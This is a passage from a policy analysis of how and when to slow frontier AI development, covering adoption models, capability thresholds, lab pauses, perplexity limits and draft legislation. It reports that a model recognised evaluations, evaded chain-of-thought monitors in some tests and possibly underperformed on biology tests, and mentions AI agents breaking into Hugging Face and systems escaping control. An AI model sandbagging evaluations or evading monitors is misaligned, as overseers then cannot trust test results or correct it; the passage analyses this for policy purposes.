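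Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off. No forecaster can tell the two apart, yet one implies decades of use and the other an immediate halt, so the model is a poor basis for choosing a stopping date. It does show why people who agree about the technology can disagree about the policy. It also assumes that society can stop at any time, an ability Collingridge expected governments to lose.

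Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology, but some may be unable to switch back after a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so it is best to start in the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Private companies move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

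Their most surprising result is that adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, if the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and with faster growth the loss from a short delay is smaller relative to the long-run gains. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster improvement justifies faster adoption only when the potential damage is small.

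Adoption in the example is slow partly because it takes a long time to learn whether a disaster is coming. The example assumes a 20% chance that one is coming and, if so, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen only to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that little is known about the true values of these assumptions. Their model also concerns adoption across the economy, so it gives little guidance about a lab that uses a new model in its own research.

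### The case for waiting

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that society learns about harms simply as time passes. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if regulators learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. In related work, he finds that in many scenarios it is better to make companies pay for harm afterwards than to restrict them in advance. This argument is strong for products such as hiring software, where a court can award damages and the company can withdraw the product. It is much weaker when the first serious failure might be irreversible, or larger than any company could pay for.

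*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator tightens or loosens as evidence comes in. In their model, this gives the best worst-case result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The company can go more slowly than the cap if its private information is worrying. But the regulator must measure scale, which is harder when better methods get more out of the same computing power.

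A delay also gives safety researchers time to make AI less dangerous, but nobody knows how much they would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by at most a year. Without new safety knowledge, the most advanced AI in the scenario would pose about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. Reducing the risk to the ceiling would take about 17 of the 30 months available if the lab put all its computing into safety research.

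If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the research would take 34 months and the government could not keep both promises. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. An adviser should therefore ask what a lab would do during a delay as well as how long the delay should last.

### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AGI would have sudden effects, argue for resilience. Governments can make society better at withstanding and recovering from harm without predicting which AI system will cause it. Hospitals with secure software and tested backups, for example, are better protected against any attacker, human or AI. But resilience works best when failures are limited and society can recover, so it offers less protection against AI that people can no longer correct or stop.

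Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a way to time such preparations. A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later, as costs fall. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should use it to prepare, since they can't keep the capability scarce forever.

Suppose, as estimated earlier, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A group with a tenth of a leading lab's computing budget could then match the lab's model after about two years. A defence that takes 18 months to prepare would be ready in time even if the government started on the day the lab's model appeared, but one that takes 36 months would have to start a year before that day. With equal weights on the fast and slow views, the two-year delay lowers the chance that a 36-month defence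 started in 2027 is too late from 39% to about 26%.

The main advantage of this approach is that a government can respond to a model it has seen instead of guessing when one will arrive. But the buffer disappears if a developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a spy steals them. It also offers no protection against the first developer, which could lose control of its own system or use it to seize power as soon as the capability exists.

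### Which measures to start now

Some measures are worth taking on any timeline because they cost little and help even if AGI never arrives. They include reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical staff in government, securing critical software and detecting disease outbreaks early. Other measures are worthwhile only if the danger is close. A halt to frontier training, a limit on automated AI research, or an order to move computing power from serving customers to safety work would give up large benefits for little gain if TED-AI were decades away.

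The break-even formula can help sort the measures in between. The ratios of H to C below are invented. The last column uses the values of p for a rule with a six-month lead time and a one-year wait.

| Measure | H divided by C | Break-even p | When to start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and disclosure of internal AI use | 200 | 0.5% | On either view |
| Outside audits of safety practices | 20 | 5% | On the fast view or with equal weights |
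| A one-year halt to frontier training | 4 | 20% | On the fast view only |

Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone would consider the ratio of 4 too low for the halt. At a ratio above about 85, even the slow view would justify starting now, provided the halt worked. Someone who expects a halt mainly to give the lead to a less careful developer would put q near or below zero, and no timeline would then justify a halt.

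## Triggers and agreed slowdowns: whether they work

A legislature that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can pass a rule now that takes effect only when an AI system shows a specified ability. Such rules are called if-then commitments, and companies make them too. An if-then commitment needs a measure of the ability, a threshold on that measure, a response for when a model crosses the threshold, and someone to check that the company measures honestly and responds as promised.

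The threshold has to be below the dangerous level, because testing and responding take time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and horizons double every four months. A lab tests its models every three months and needs five months to build the safeguards. A model might cross the threshold just after a test, so up to eight months could pass before the safeguards were ready. Horizons would double twice in that time, so the threshold should be 25 hours. If horizons doubled every two months, it would have to be about six hours. A threshold that was low enough when a company set it can therefore become too high if progress speeds up.

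### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a model was High if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI then had to meet a stricter security standard. A model was Critical if it could carry out AI research entirely on its own, and OpenAI then had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

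GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High. The system card (the safety report published with the model), as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes five tests, including finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and evaluation. Nothing in the 2025 wording forbade a release at this level, so the commitment worked as written. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for openly reporting that the model had reached High.

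But the announcement came late for this danger, because OpenAI had already been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally. The phrase "externally released" also leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. A threshold for self-improvement should apply when a lab first uses a model in its own research.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Based on mixed results, Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised it was being evaluated and underperformed on some biology tests, deliberately or not. A model that can recognise a test could in principle stay below a threshold by doing badly.

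Outside groups tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, while OpenAI itself judged its ability to self-improve. The legal penalty for breaking the policy would be small. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. At its revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

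### Anthropic's threshold at a doubled pace

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. METR staff now think that it has, although METR's plausible range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3, and AI accounts for only part of the speed-up. The answer therefore depends on which speed-up is counted and who estimates it.

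A regulator could address this by putting the burden of proof on companies, treating a threshold as crossed unless the whole plausible range lies below it. Given METR's range, Anthropic would then count as having crossed the threshold, while a company with a range of 1.1 to 1.6 would not. Companies would also have a reason to measure more precisely, because a wider range would be more likely to reach the threshold.

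Even if everyone agreed that the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic might not pause, because in February it dropped its unconditional pledge to do so. The threshold's legal force is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California separate from its own scaling policy. This arrangement lets a company put its more demanding promises in the document that the state doesn't enforce.

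### Pausing without an agreement

Slowdowns in 2026 came mostly from company decisions rather than thresholds. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly. He cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building new AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how dangerous systems behave. Researchers can learn this from current models, so he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

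Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking adequate time for safety work, without halting training. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders can't confirm that labs are keeping their other promises, including any promise to slow down.

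Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is better evidence of caution than any statement. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later. Outsiders had no agreed test for whether the safety work was finished.

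OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think pauses of this kind are enough. In a September essay, he promised on OpenAI's behalf to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but also called for broader intervention. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards.

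### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed a measure for such standards on 22 November. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it hasn't seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens

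Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.8, which means uncertainty equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens 80%, 50%, 80% and 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.46.

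Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although this shows competitors where the company stands. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These small increases came with large gains in ability. OpenAI began getting answers to long-standing mathematical questions one after another after it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

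Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The progress he has in mind includes a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks a rush of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could come as soon as 2027.

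On 30 November OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy, adding that the limits should evolve as safety methods and human abilities improve. It would base the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor a date for it; OpenAI's statement didn't either. The proposal therefore has a measure and the outline of a response, but still no threshold and no one to do the checking.

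Scores from different labs are hard to compare because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one lab's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. The first model's loss per token is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0, so a limit of 0.9 would stop only one of the labs. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.2. The labs would still need to use the same test passages, because code is easier to predict than conversation, and to exclude those passages from training, because a model predicts text it was trained on too well.

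A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training, including the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of it. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of unseen text is small. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that people at rival companies have doubts too, and that Microsoft's AI chief thinks labs' scores aren't directly comparable.

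A limit on perplexity is still better than one on training compute, because perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for many possible limits. It would work best as one of several triggers, with an independent body scoring each lab's models on secret passages of text. The body would need to verify that it had the lab's strongest model, because a lab near the limit would have a reason to submit a weaker one.

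### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Anthropic made its own proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says it is time to slow down enough to "navigate it safely". He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic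 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delay a proactive step, so he did not present it as a response to crossing a threshold.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, so the pause set it back less than it would have a few weeks before. Its shares rose 5% that day, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to do much damage, but one day in a volatile first fortnight of trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

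The most original measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei wants a law to set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs and let an agency extend it substantially.

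The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the trial absurdly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

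A fixed wait slows development most when speed is most dangerous, an advantage this sum leaves out. If each generation helps to build the next in half the time, the gaps between generations shrink towards zero. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, which is hardly a limit, while a 90-day wait allows four. The longer wait would barely slow a lab that releases one major model a year, but would greatly slow one in a runaway acceleration.

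Enforcement would depend on distinguishing capability research from safety research. For example, a new model that removed dangerous material from training data might also make its successor more capable. Evaluators would need records of which model worked on which project, and the authority to question whether a project was classified correctly. At present Anthropic can shorten or abandon its trial without breaking any law. Now that it is a listed company, shareholders could sue it for lying about the trial, but not simply for ending it.

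### What governments have done

The American government has already stopped a company from offering frontier models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June under export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. A government can therefore act within days, without a new law. But export controls were designed for other purposes and came with no published safety threshold, so other companies could not learn from the episode how to keep their own models available.

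The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is closer to a shared standard. Its signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei says it recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. But Scripps News describes it as a commitment by companies to police themselves. A signatory that broke it would risk embarrassment and losing political favour, but would not be fined. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

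Congress has several proposals for binding rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated by October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

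This test is hard to meet when the danger is self-improvement. A model that made AI research four times faster might not pose a foreseeable risk of attack, and a judge would then have no grounds to suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators from both parties have also drafted a bill. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replies that the pacing ideas were too new to put into legal language.

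Amodei's November principles go further. They would require labs to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let an agency block models without adequate safeguards for their abilities, even if no danger was imminent. States could mostly set stricter rules than federal law, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help such a bill, but President Trump could still veto it.

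| Measure | Who verifies it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Mainly OpenAI | Reputation, and possibly a small fine in California |
| Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold | Anthropic, with partial access for METR | Reputation; a fine only if its Californian framework includes the promise |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Nothing, since OpenAI chose when to end it |
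| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, and evaluators if they see enough | Reputation; shareholder claims if it lies |
| Perplexity limits | Nobody yet | Nothing, since no limit exists |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Reputation and political favour |
| Anthropic's October draft, if passed | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | Suspension of the model by court order |

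### The case against slowing down

Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as the work of "negative forces". His administration has relied on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain an AI boom that technology leaders say drives the economy. On this view, a slowdown would certainly reduce growth and delay medical progress, while the disaster it is meant to prevent may never come. That is a fair objection to a long halt based on weak evidence. It has less force against an if-then rule whose threshold tracks the danger, because such a rule imposes little burden until a model crosses that threshold.

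Opponents also argue that American rules would bind only American labs. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says Chinese labs released new flagship models almost every month in 2026, and that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. If the gap is really that small, the US can't slow down much for safety without losing its lead. Amodei replies that export controls can slow China and that the American lead allows for reasonable precautions. One index isn't enough evidence to settle the disagreement. The objection is stronger against a 90-day wait per model generation than against audits and risk assessments, which a lab can largely do while it keeps working.

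Amodei's September essay was also poorly received in China, where the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". His support for export controls makes an agreement harder to reach, because he is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind in AI.

Hot Air's other complaint is that regulation would entrench Anthropic. It quotes a critic who says Anthropic's draft covers models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. That could subject much smaller companies to regulation, although Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier developers. Congress could test his claim by asking him to accept a higher threshold or one based on research spending.

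The piece also claims that Anthropic and its associates control the organisations that would do the auditing. It offers little evidence, but the draft does let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be lenient with the client. Congress could remove that incentive by charging labs a fee and letting the Commerce Department choose who inspects them.
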